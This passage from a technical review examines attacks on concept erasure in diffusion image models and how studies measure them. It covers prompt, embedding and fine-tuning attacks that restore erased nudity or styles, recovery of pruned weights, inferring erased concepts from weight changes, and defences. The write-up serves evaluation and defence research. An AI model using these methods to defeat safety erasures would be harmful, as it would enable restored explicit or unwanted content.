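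The change in the weights can also give away which concept the makers removed, as Deng and colleagues showed with TRACER in October 2026. The idea is easiest to see in the earlier toy example of UCE, where the old matrix was (3, 1), the new one was (1, 1), and "Van Gogh" had the embedding (1, 0). The difference between the matrices is (−2, 0), which responds only to the first number of an embedding. For a word with embedding $x$, scaled to length 1, and a change of weights $\Delta W$, the share of the change that the word accounts for is

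$$\phi(x) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

"Van Gogh" scores 4/4 = 1, and "art", at (0, 1), scores 0. "Monet", at (0.8, 0.6), scores 2.56/4 = 0.64 because its embedding is close to that of "Van Gogh" and the edit affected it too.

TRACER does this for every matrix that changed and combines the results, after adjusting for directions that most words share. It picks the word that accounts for the most change, then the word that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. It stops when the leading candidate no longer stands out from the rest, which gives an estimate of how many concepts the developer erased. The attacker doesn't need to know the erasure method. Deng and colleagues report that TRACER is 150 to 137,000 times faster than the alternatives they adapted for image models, which test each candidate with the model or compare pictures from before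 and after the erasure.

The change in the weights lines up with a word's embedding, which fits the view that erasure mostly alters how the model responds to a name. This isn't proof, because a method that destroyed the concept could leave a similar pattern in the weights.

People who asked a developer to erase them have a privacy problem whichever explanation is right. The original model can draw thousands of people, and nothing in it shows which of them objected, but comparing it with the erased version could reveal who did.

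## Can success rates from different papers be compared?

Success rates for the same attack on the same erasure method vary widely between studies. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 76.05% on ESD's nudity erasure in its developers' own test, but three other groups reported rates from 3.51% to 61% for the same pairing.

| Study | Prompts | What counted as nudity | ESD, no attack | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
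| Zhang and colleagues | 142 | NudeNet detector | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | 200 | a detector not used in the BEAP search | 46% | 61% |
| Tae and colleagues, permissive rule | 95 | NudeNet, nine body-part classes | 9.12% | 16.84% |
| *VisualErase* | probably 142 | vision-language model | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Tae and colleagues, strict rule | 95 | NudeNet, five body-part classes | 0.70% | 3.51% |

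The groups used different prompts, judges and ways of counting, and probably different copies of ESD. The *VisualErase* row is the most striking because its UnlearnDiffAtk scores on erased models all match whole numbers of prompts out of 142, though the figure without an attack seems to come from a smaller set. If the team reused Zhang and colleagues' prompts, the two studies counted 108 and 8 successes on the same prompts.

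### What NudeNet counts

NudeNet is a neural network that finds body parts in pictures. It labels each part and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers decide which parts count as nudity and the minimum score required.

Gandikota and colleagues counted nine classes of exposed body part, and many later papers do the same. Four of the nine are armpits, belly, feet and male chest, which also appear in ordinary beach photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) still uses all nine, with a threshold of 0.6. Chin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets it at 0.8 to offset false alarms. *TEA* (2026) uses two thresholds in one study, 0.6 for most prompt sets and 0.45 for one.

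The choice of which classes to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026), which works on a different type of image generator, lists NudeNet's detections on I2P by class. The unerased model had 1,042 detections, and 485 of them were armpits. UCE reduced the total by 38%, to 646, but detections in the five classes that indicate explicit nudity rose from 303 to 345.

NudeNet also misses many nude images. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the common detectors on pictures whose content they knew. Of the Stable Diffusion images that NudeNet flagged as nude, 99.6% were, but it caught only 56.9% of the nude images. At these error rates, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of nearly 18%.

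*VisualErase* reports the opposite problem, that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit images. Both findings can be right, because Liu and colleagues compared images made from prompts with and without the concept, while an erased model often produces something in between, such as a blurred figure. False alarms are probably most common on these in-between images.

### Q16, style classifiers and object classifiers

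For violence and other harmful content, most studies use Q16. It labels an image appropriate or inappropriate depending on which of two learned embeddings is closer to the image's CLIP embedding, so it can't identify what makes an image inappropriate. Liu and colleagues found that it caught only 5.8% of generated nude images. One possible reason, given in *UnsafeBench* (2024), is that developers trained most safety classifiers on real-world images.

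Q16 is also the judge for the 35.42% that Tae and colleagues list for ESD before any attack. That figure is for violence and comes from a different set of 256 prompts, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.70% for nudity.

Painting styles are usually identified with the 129-class classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on WikiArt. Liu and colleagues found that it does well on WikiArt but generalises poorly to generated images. Tae and colleagues could not use its top prediction on Flux, because even the unerased model scored 0% for both Van Gogh and Picasso, so they counted its top three predictions instead.

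*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a match when the artist is among the classifier's top ten predictions, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) instead uses an image-text model to choose among 1,119 artists. A "Van Gogh rate" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

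Object classifiers are more dependable, but they also miss some objects. In Liu and colleagues' test, the standard classifier, ResNet-50, recognised 70.2% of generated parachutes and 75.8% of generated churches, with almost no false positives. So a model that drew a parachute every time would score about 70%. Celebrity detectors instead tend to give false positives. The *VisualErase* team checked all eight images that the detector had counted as recoveries of Taylor Swift by three prompt attacks on the team's own model, and none looked like her.

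*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* points out that a method can also get a low success rate because its images collapse into nonsense.

Some recent papers have switched to judging images with vision-language models, which can take the whole picture into account. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) does this for nudity, but still reports NudeNet scores to allow comparison with earlier work. That seems the right compromise, since a better judge makes new results more accurate but harder to compare with old ones.

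### One erased model under two rules

Tae and colleagues scored the same images under a strict rule, which counts only the five explicit classes, and a permissive rule, which counts all nine. The prompts, models and attacks are therefore identical. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | ESD, strict | ESD, permissive | Concept ablation, strict | Concept ablation, permissive |
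|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 9.12 | 10.53 | 24.21 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 3.51 | 16.84 | 0.00 | 46.67 |
| Prompting4Debugging | 5.26 | 23.16 | 0.00 | 50.18 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 11.23 | 24.21 | 9.47 | 52.98 |
| ReFLUX | 8.77 | 22.46 | 13.68 | 50.88 |
| Concept Score Relearning | 35.79 | 52.98 | 38.25 | 53.33 |

The original model scored 52.28% under the strict rule and 69.47% under the permissive one.

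On concept ablation, Ring-A-Bell and Concept Score Relearning both score about 53% under the permissive rule, but 9.47% and 38.25% respectively under the strict rule. Much of the difference between the rules comes from armpit detections. In one batch of 285 images, 44 counted only under the permissive rule, and NudeNet had found armpits in 26 of those. Tae and colleagues prefer the strict rule but acknowledge that it misses some explicit images, for example when the figure faces away.

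Switching from the strict to the permissive rule raises UnlearnDiffAtk's score on ESD from 3.51% to 16.84%, so the rule explains only part of the gap to Zhang and colleagues' 76.05%.

### Prompts, tries and the rate before the attack

The choice of prompts limits how high an attack can score. Zhang and colleagues report checking that the original model could draw the concept from their prompts. Tae and colleagues used 95 I2P prompts with a nudity score above 50%, and the original model produced explicit nudity in only about half of the images. An attack that perfectly restored the original model would therefore score close to 100% in the first study and about 52% in the second.

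Studies also count successes differently. Chin and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of three images shows the concept, while Tae and colleagues count each image separately. If each image independently has a 20% chance of showing the concept, the success rate is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, by the first method and 20% by the second.

The success rate before any attack also differs. It is zero in Chin and colleagues' filtered test and 20.42% in Zhang and colleagues' test, whose total includes the prompts that needed no attack.

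One way to correct for the ceiling and the starting rate is to calculate how much of the lost ability an attack brought back:

$$R = \frac{\text{rate after attack} - \text{rate after erasure}}{\text{rate of original model} - \text{rate after erasure}}$$

For Concept Score Relearning on ESD, $R$ is 68% under the strict rule and 73% under the permissive one, so the choice of rule makes little difference. For UnlearnDiffAtk on the same model, $R$ is 5% and 13% respectively. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of UnlearnDiffAtk, it is about 70% if the original model counts as 100%. The correction therefore doesn't close the gap between the two tests.

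This measure also fails when the erasure hardly worked. In the BEAP study, ESD had lowered the rate only from 50% to 46%, so the measure gives UnlearnDiffAtk a meaningless 375%.

Van Gogh's style allows a cleaner comparison because both groups used 50 prompts, the same classifier and the same top-three rule. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD was 76% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 8% in Tae and colleagues' study. Without an attack, the rates were 16% and 4%. The classifier can't explain this difference because it was the same in both studies, so the remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the copy of ESD and the way each group ran the attack.

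### Attacks that do worse than no attack

An attacker can always fall back on the original prompt, so an attack should never score lower than using no attack. Zhang and colleagues count successes in a way that makes a lower score impossible. But in Tae and colleagues' strict results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk scored lower than no attack for four of six erasure methods, and Prompting4Debugging did for five.

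Tae and colleagues may have reproduced the rival attacks poorly. They ran the official code on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they did not misread the method, but that doesn't guarantee a good search. On concept ablation, UnlearnDiffAtk produced no explicit detections but raised the permissive rate from 24.21% to 46.67%, so the search evidently pushed the images towards bare skin without reaching the concept.

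A low score for an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack is weak, especially in a paper that introduces a competing one. Papers that introduce defences call for the same caution, since a poorly run attack makes any defence look strong. In the *VisualErase* tests, Concept Inversion scored 46.5% on ESD's nudity model but only 3.5% on the original model, which scored 35.6% with no attack. Learning an embedding for a concept shouldn't make an unerased model ten times less likely to draw it, so the attack probably didn't work as intended on the original model.

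Copying published numbers avoids bad reproductions but again mixes results from different test conditions. The Van Gogh table in *VisualErase* almost certainly copies its entry for UnlearnDiffAtk against concept ablation, because it repeats the impossible 77% that Zhang and colleagues reported.

### What each attack needs

Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs, and success rates don't show this. The times were measured on different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

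| Attack | Erased weights | Original model | Example images | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion | yes | no | 6 for a style, 30 for an object | one search per concept on a data-centre GPU |
| Prompting4Debugging | yes | yes | none | 35 to 51 minutes per prompt |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | yes | no | 1 | 26 to 39 minutes per prompt |
| Ring-A-Bell | no | only a text encoder | none | up to about 52 minutes per prompt |
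| BEAP | no | no | none | about 32 generated images per prompt |
| DreamBooth | yes | no | a few | about 4 minutes per concept |
| Concept Score Relearning | yes | yes | none (the original model draws 40) | 2.4 minutes per concept, or 5 on Flux |

Prompt attacks repeat their computation for every prompt, while relearning needs only one training run per concept. A 36% success rate after a few minutes of training is therefore very different from a 36% rate after a day of searching for prompts.

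### Why recover what anyone can download?

An obvious objection to these attacks is that people who want to misuse image generators have much easier options. The public original model draws on request the pictures that an attack takes half an hour per prompt to recover. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, which tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Seven of them undressed a woman in a photograph on a plain request, and only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation.

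The researchers answer that they are testing the erasure method. Chin and colleagues present Prompting4Debugging as a tool for developers, who have both the original and erased models and want to find failures before release. They argue that developers should use all the information available, even if a real attacker might not have it.

This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every claim that people draw from the results. For a developer who publishes only the erased model, the relevant results come from UnlearnDiffAtk, Concept Inversion, DreamBooth and BEAP, which don't need the original model. Results from Prompting4Debugging and Concept Score Relearning, which require the original, are still useful because they show that the erasure method left something recoverable, but this is a smaller threat.

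The objection also leaves out people who chose the erased model because they didn't want the concept. If a children's drawing app uses an erased checkpoint and routine fine-tuning brings the concept back, it doesn't matter to the app's users that the original model was free to download.

### Shared benchmarks

*M-ErasureBench* removes several of these differences by using the same classes and object detector for ESD, UCE and Receler. It also fixes the base prompts, with five phrasings and 30 random seeds for each class. The benchmark covers typed prompts, learned embeddings and inverted noise, which is the method *TINA* uses. It tests inverted noise both with and without access to the erased weights.

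The three erased models drew the object in 15% to 27% of images when prompted with the plain class name. The table gives the results for attacks with prompts and with inverted noise.

| Attack | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Noise inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

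The three methods rank differently under different attacks, even with one detector and one set of classes. ESD was the weakest against Ring-A-Bell and the strongest when the noise came from the original model. The results in the middle row are nearly identical even though the methods are very different, which is consistent with the concern that inverted noise carries much of the picture. The benchmark also leaves out nudity and painting styles, where judges disagree most.

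Liu and colleagues assembled a dataset of real and generated images with known content, partly so that researchers can train better detectors on it. They also propose scoring every method on forgetting, preservation of other content, image quality, robustness and efficiency. When they re-tested ten methods, most did poorly on at least some of these measures, especially preservation and robustness. They criticise an earlier benchmark, Six-CD, which covers six kinds of concept, because it relies on existing detectors and so inherits their errors.

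Most tests prompt the model only with the erased concept's name, but someone who erases "vehicle" presumably also wants the prompts "car" and "red car" to stop producing vehicles. The SEE benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) covers such narrower and combined concepts, and also tests for damage to neighbouring ones.

Even when papers use the same judge and the same model, their success rates depend on which attacks they try. *VisualErase* ran seven attacks on ESD's nudity model, and the success rates ranged from 0.7% for a prompt attack called MMA to 46.5% for Concept Inversion. A paper that had tried only the three weakest attacks would have found ESD almost perfectly robust.

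## Have newer erasure methods held up against attack?

Most newer methods resist the attack their makers trained or tested them against but do much worse against other attacks. Designers have tried training the model against simulated attacks, setting the weights that carry a concept to zero, and preparing the model for later fine-tuning. STEREO, which has done best in outside tests, also seems to change much else about the model.

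### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly searches for an input that breaks the model, then trains the model to withstand it. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to concept erasure by attaching small networks to the U-Net and training them on the concept's name and on adversarial prompts. The aim was to stop the model from generating the concept in response to any paraphrased or learned prompt.

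The best-known method of this kind is AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, developed. Several of them had also built UnlearnDiffAtk. The method alternates between an attack and a repair:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde{c}, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \tilde{c}, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

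$$\text{where}\quad c_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The second line is the attack. It searches for an input $c'$ that makes the model in training predict what the original model $\theta^*$ predicts for the concept $c$, much as Prompting4Debugging does. The first line is the repair. It applies ESD's loss to the attack's input and adds a penalty if the model's predictions change for ordinary prompts $\tilde{c}$, such as photos of everyday objects. In the running example, the erased model predicts 0.10 for "Van Gogh". Suppose the attack finds an input for which the erased model still predicts 0.28 and the original model predicts 0.30. The repair then pulls the 0.28 down towards 0.10, and the attack starts again. AdvUnlearn repeats this for 1,000 rounds.

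Zhang and colleagues found this recipe by trial and error. The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from each version. FID measures how much a model's pictures differ from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Version | Part of the model trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with simulated attacks | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
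| The same, with the penalty for ordinary prompts | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| The same, with the penalty for ordinary prompts | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| ESD alone | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Training against simulated attacks alone made the model more resistant to attack but damaged its images. Adding a penalty restored image quality but lost most of the gain in resistance. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net reduced this trade-off considerably, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this version. After it erased Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2% of prompts, compared with 36% for ESD. For churches, the rates were 6% and 60%.

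AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder and leaves the U-Net as it was, so anyone with a published checkpoint can restore the original Stable Diffusion by putting the public text encoder back, without any attack. Zhang and colleagues present easy swapping as an advantage, since the hardened encoder also works in related models. It cut attack success from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper, a customised version. The hardened encoder is useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it doesn't stop users who hold the weights from recovering erased concepts.

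AdvUnlearn's own paper also showed that the defence was much weaker against learned embeddings. Concept Inversion, which uses them, recovered nudity on 39.44% of prompts, Van Gogh's style on 28% and parachutes on 48%. It averaged about 37% over the six concepts tested, compared with 9% for UnlearnDiffAtk. *BARRIER* reported an even wider gap between the two attacks.

### AEGIS and the copy of AdvUnlearn it beat

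Li and colleagues designed AEGIS on the theory that a single word represents a concept poorly. When they erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's noise predictions changed a lot for that word and its closest synonym, but hardly at all for three more loosely related terms. AEGIS therefore repeatedly moves an embedding closer to the center of the whole group of related words and steers the model away from that embedding. It also trains against adversarial prompts. Rather than also train on ordinary prompts, it limits how far the weights can move from their original values.

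At release, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 8.45% of nudity prompts, 12% of Van Gogh prompts and 6% of church prompts. The nudity model's FID was 17.43, indicating less loss of image quality than with AdvUnlearn. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack's success rates rose to 26.76% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 16% for church.

The comparison with AdvUnlearn is misleading because it mixes two versions of the method. Li and colleagues give the nudity rate for the weaker U-Net version, 64.79%, because they wanted every method to change the same part of the model. But the FID beside it, 19.34, belongs to the text-encoder version. Their Van Gogh results also seem to contain a copying mistake. Receler's rates under Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, 62% and 36%, match ESD's exactly, and two other methods repeat two further columns in the same way. Receler's rates on nudity (64.79%)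 and churches (50%) don't have this problem, and they are only slightly better than ESD's 73.24% and 60%.

### Nine erased models, five attacks

The broadest outside test so far is in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, which mainly introduces another erasure method, CeFlune, and another attack, IVO. CeFlune compares how each layer of the model responds to the concept's name and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the layers whose responses differ. To erase parachutes, it retrained six layers.

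The CeFlune team erased six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench) with nine methods and attacked every resulting model in five ways. RECALL uses an optimised picture as a prompt. IVO optimises the starting noise, beginning from noise that reconstructs a photograph of the concept. The table gives success rates averaged over the six concepts. The test without an attack used 200 prompts per concept, and the attacks used 80 of those.

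| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0 | 18.5 | 6.9 | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 23.3 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| SalUn | 13.3 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| RECE | 8.0 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 11.8 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| AEGIS | 25.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 72.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
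| AdvUnlearn | 6.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| CeFlune | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

In the CeFlune tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS 72.5% of the time, more often than against ESD and well above the 6% to 12% that AEGIS's developers had reported. The concept also appeared in a quarter of AEGIS's images with no attack at all, so the CeFlune team may have tested a poor copy. The team used official weights where these existed and otherwise ran the developers' code.

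AdvUnlearn held up better. On the same six concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk's average success rate against it rose from about 9% in AdvUnlearn's original tests to 25.7% in the CeFlune team's. The two sets of tests used different prompts and judges, and the CeFlune team's top-ten rule for Van Gogh makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. AdvUnlearn still resists prompt attacks about twice as well as ESD does.

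In the table, Prompting4Debugging scored below the no-attack rate for seven of the nine methods, so its results are little help in judging the defences. RECALL and IVO use their own pictures of the concept, so the attacks may have supplied the content themselves. IVO's success against ESD fell from 95.42% to 60.83% when it started from random noise instead of a photograph. IVO also makes 30 images per prompt and keeps the best one. Its scores fairly measure what a patient attacker could get, but they are a poor measure of what was left in the weights.

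CeFlune has the lowest average over the five attacks, 23.69% compared with 28.09% for STEREO. Its lead comes mainly from the RECALL and IVO attacks. CeFlune, AdvUnlearn and STEREO perform about equally against UnlearnDiffAtk.

### What robustness costs the rest of the model

The CeFlune paper also tested for side effects after erasing Van Gogh's style. Each model generated pictures in the styles of five other painters, including Monet and Munch. The paper measured how often a classifier failed to identify the painter, and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched their prompts.

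| Method | Other painters missing | CLIP match, other painters | CLIP match, ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.2% | 31.54 | 30.38 |
| UCE | 12.8% | 31.10 | 30.58 |
| CeFlune | 22.8% | 24.93 | 27.38 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.2% | 29.93 | 30.06 |
| ESD | 37.0% | 29.05 | 28.98 |
| ConceptPrune | 39.2% | 28.44 | 29.07 |

CeFlune keeps the painters recognisable more often than AdvUnlearn or ESD, but its pictures fit their prompts noticeably worse than any other method's in the table. The CeFlune paper describes related and unrelated concepts as "largely intact", which understates the fall in prompt match from 31.54 to 24.93. On the parachute model, the match on general captions dropped from 25.75 to 19.58.

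STEREO has held up best against attacks in other researchers' tests. In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from it on 8% of prompts and Concept Inversion on 4%, compared with 92% and 69% for ESD. In *BARRIER*, two prompt attacks and Concept Inversion each had a success rate of at most 4.21% against STEREO. Their rates against the BARRIER method, which uses no simulated attacks, were 37.89%, 16.84% and 13.68%.

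How much STEREO gives up for this robustness depends on the measure. The Push-Pull study scored how far each erased model's images had drifted from the original model's, and STEREO drifted by 139.47, ESD by 13.94 and UCE by 4.05. *SuMa* (2025), which introduces a rival method, also reports that STEREO resists Concept Inversion but loses image quality, and that AdvUnlearn and a similar method called RACE remain vulnerable to that attack. But in the CeFlune study, STEREO's general CLIP score fell only from 25.75 to 24.74. Both results can be true if STEREO's images still match their captions but look quite different from the original model's.

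The SuMa paper reports good results on narrow concepts such as a single celebrity or a garbage truck, with attack success rates close to STEREO's. In the Push-Pull test, however, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from a SuMa model on 83% of prompts. This is a harsh test, because nudity is a much broader concept than SuMa was meant to erase.

### Zeroing the weights that carry a concept

If a concept lives in particular weights, a developer might simply delete them. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, do this in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately. They run the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and score every weight by its size times the size of the signal it receives:

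$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert H_j\rVert_2$ measures how strongly input $j$ was active over all the prompts. The method flags a weight if its score for the Van Gogh prompts is among the highest in its row and exceeds its score for the plain prompts. Suppose a weight is −0.4 and its input has strength 5 for Van Gogh and 2 for plain cats. The scores are 2.0 and 0.8, so the method flags the weight if 2.0 is among the highest scores in its row. The method repeats this for the first ten or so of the 50 generation steps and sets to zero every weight flagged at any of them.

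Pruning deletes only about 0.12% of the model's weights and requires no training. Chavhan and colleagues write that it can remove concepts permanently and that it resists attacks made with or without access to the weights.

Independent studies disagree about how well ConceptPrune resists attack. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) compares several methods on nudity under three sets of difficult prompts, and found ConceptPrune the most robust, ahead of the paper's own method. This deserves some weight, since researchers rarely rank a competing method above their own. But in the CeFlune study, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 61.3% of prompts against ConceptPrune, slightly more than against ESD. The results may differ because the first study seems to have used ready-made adversarial prompts, while the second searched for new ones on each erased model. ConceptPrune also transferred badly to Stable Diffusion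 3, a newer architecture. When the CeFlune team adapted it, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16.

Deleting weights creates another weakness, since the zeros show exactly where the concept was. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this to build an attack that needs no images, no training and no original model. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind AdvUnlearn.) To see what an attacker would have to recover, they first tested the signs and sizes of the deleted weights separately. Restoring the right signs with random sizes revived the concept far better than restoring the right sizes with random signs.

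To guess the signs, they treat the pruned matrix as a table with missing entries and look for the simplest matrix $M$ that agrees with the entries still there:

$$\min_M\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P_\Omega(X) - P_\Omega(M)\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_*$$

$X$ is the pruned matrix, $P_\Omega$ keeps only the surviving entries, and the last term is small when the rows of $M$ are mostly combinations of a few patterns. In a two-by-two table with rows (2, −1) and (4, ?), the simplest completion makes the second row twice the first, so the missing entry is −2. Real weight matrices follow such patterns less exactly, and the method gets just over 70% of the signs right, compared with 50% by chance. This accuracy is enough because the attack keeps only the largest recovered entries, whose signs are more reliable, and gives each the magnitude of the largest weight left in the same neuron.

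On average, recognition of the erased concepts rose from 8% to 54% in about seven minutes. This would matter most to a developer who never published the original model, because the attack needs only the pruned file.

Zhang and colleagues propose filling the holes with random numbers instead of zeros. They calculate the chance that a weight within a distance $w$ of zero is a filler:

$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_M}\right)}{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_M}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_U}\right)}$$

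where $\alpha$ is the share of fillers, $\sigma_M$ their spread and $\sigma_U$ the spread of the untouched weights. Suppose 1% of a layer's weights are fillers. If their spread is a hundredth of the others', then about 38% of the weights within two filler spreads of zero are fillers, which is a strong hint. If their spread is a tenth of the others', the figure is 6%. A wider spread hides the holes better but puts more noise into the model, and the erasure weakens. Only its inventors have tested this defence.

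### Making an erasure survive later training

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) addresses concept resurgence with PGU, a finishing step applied after ESD, UCE or Receler has erased a concept from a model. The step takes about six minutes.

PGU starts from a list of things that look like the erased concept. For golf balls, the best list contained ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The program runs the U-Net on these prompts and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. It then finds the main directions in which those inputs vary, collects them as the columns of a matrix $M$, and continues training for 100 steps with those directions removed from every gradient:

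$$P = MM^\top, \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \nabla_W \mathcal{L} - \nabla_W \mathcal{L}\,P$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is ESD's own loss for ESD models and the ordinary training loss on the look-alike prompts for UCE and Receler. Suppose the only recorded direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (1, 0). Subtracting the part of the gradient along that direction, (0.64, 0.48), leaves (0.36, −0.48). Updating the weights with this remainder doesn't change the layer's output for an input along (0.8, 0.6), so the layer processes pearls as it did before.

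The projection doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues write that it does. It limits only the defender's own 100 steps, and it protects the pearls. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it uses ordinary gradients, which no projection restricts. (The paper also gets the sign of its motivating condition wrong. A fine-tuning step undoes an erasure when its gradient opposes the gradient of the erasure loss, not when the two agree.) Whether PGU helps therefore has to be judged from the experiments.

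The evaluation used the ten-concept test from *The Illusion of Unlearning*, with 50 images per concept, starting with the closest concepts. The erased concept counted as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was close to the original model's. The table gives the checkpoint at which the concept revived and the highest classifier rate.

| Erased model | Concept | Rate after erasure | Fine-tuned without PGU | Fine-tuned after PGU |
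|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Golf ball | about 5% | 1st checkpoint, 75.0% | 4th checkpoint, 40.0% |
| ESD-x | Golf ball | about 5% | 4th checkpoint, 55.0% | 4th checkpoint |
| UCE | Golf ball | 80% | never erased | never erased |
| Receler | Golf ball | about 5% | no revival, 20% | no revival, 25% |
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | about 5% | 6th checkpoint, 71.4% | no revival, 28.6% |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh | about 5% | no revival, 19% | no revival, 14% |
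| UCE | Van Gogh | 11% | no revival, 24% | no revival, 14% |
| Receler | Van Gogh | 0% | no revival, 0% | no revival, 0% |

An ESD-u model that had almost stopped drawing golf balls drew them again after fine-tuning on 50 images of something else. The ESD-x model took about four times as many, roughly 200. (One figure caption numbers the checkpoints from zero, which would make the counts 100 and 250.) The first fine-tuning images are of the concept nearest to golf balls, so they are related, but 50 is still very few.

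PGU made ESD-u's erasure of golf balls as durable as ESD-x's, but did not improve ESD-x at any setting. A list of tennis balls, footballs and basketballs worked less well than one of pearls and eggs, delaying the golf balls' return only to the second checkpoint. This suggests that the U-Net's layers group things by appearance more than by category.

The Van Gogh result is less secure than the "complete protection" Aladawi and colleagues describe. The peak of 28.6% is just below their 30% threshold, and the style came back at the eighth checkpoint at two of the four strengths they tried. They chose the best strength using the same test that they report. The main results also lack a control with 100 further steps of ESD but no projection, which would show whether the projection or just the extra training made the difference. They report no image-quality scores for the hardened models.

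Their explanations also conflict. They argue that ESD-x resists better than ESD-u because restoring the link between a word and a picture takes more focused training than reversing ESD-u's widespread changes. Yet they say PGU fails on ESD-x because restoring that same link takes so little training.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) presents the main alternative to PGU. The method trains the model so that fine-tuning it on the erased concept also damages related harmless concepts. Losing "skin", for example, makes nudity harder to relearn. When Aladawi and colleagues applied it to the ESD-u models, golf balls never returned (the peak was 22.5%), while Van Gogh's style returned at the seventh checkpoint with 35.2%. Each defence did better on one of the two concepts. Meta-Unlearning takes about two hours and over 40 GB of graphics memory, compared with six minutes and 12 GB for PGU.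 It also degrades the model for people who fine-tune for innocent reasons, if their training resembles an attack.

Aladawi and colleagues did not fine-tune on images of golf balls, as someone trying to recover that concept would. The CeFlune team ran that kind of test on Van Gogh's style. They froze the weights of six erased models and trained a new LoRA add-on for each, using images that the original model had made in his style. Training lasted 100 steps with one image per step, so each model saw at most 100 of the 2,000 images in the set.

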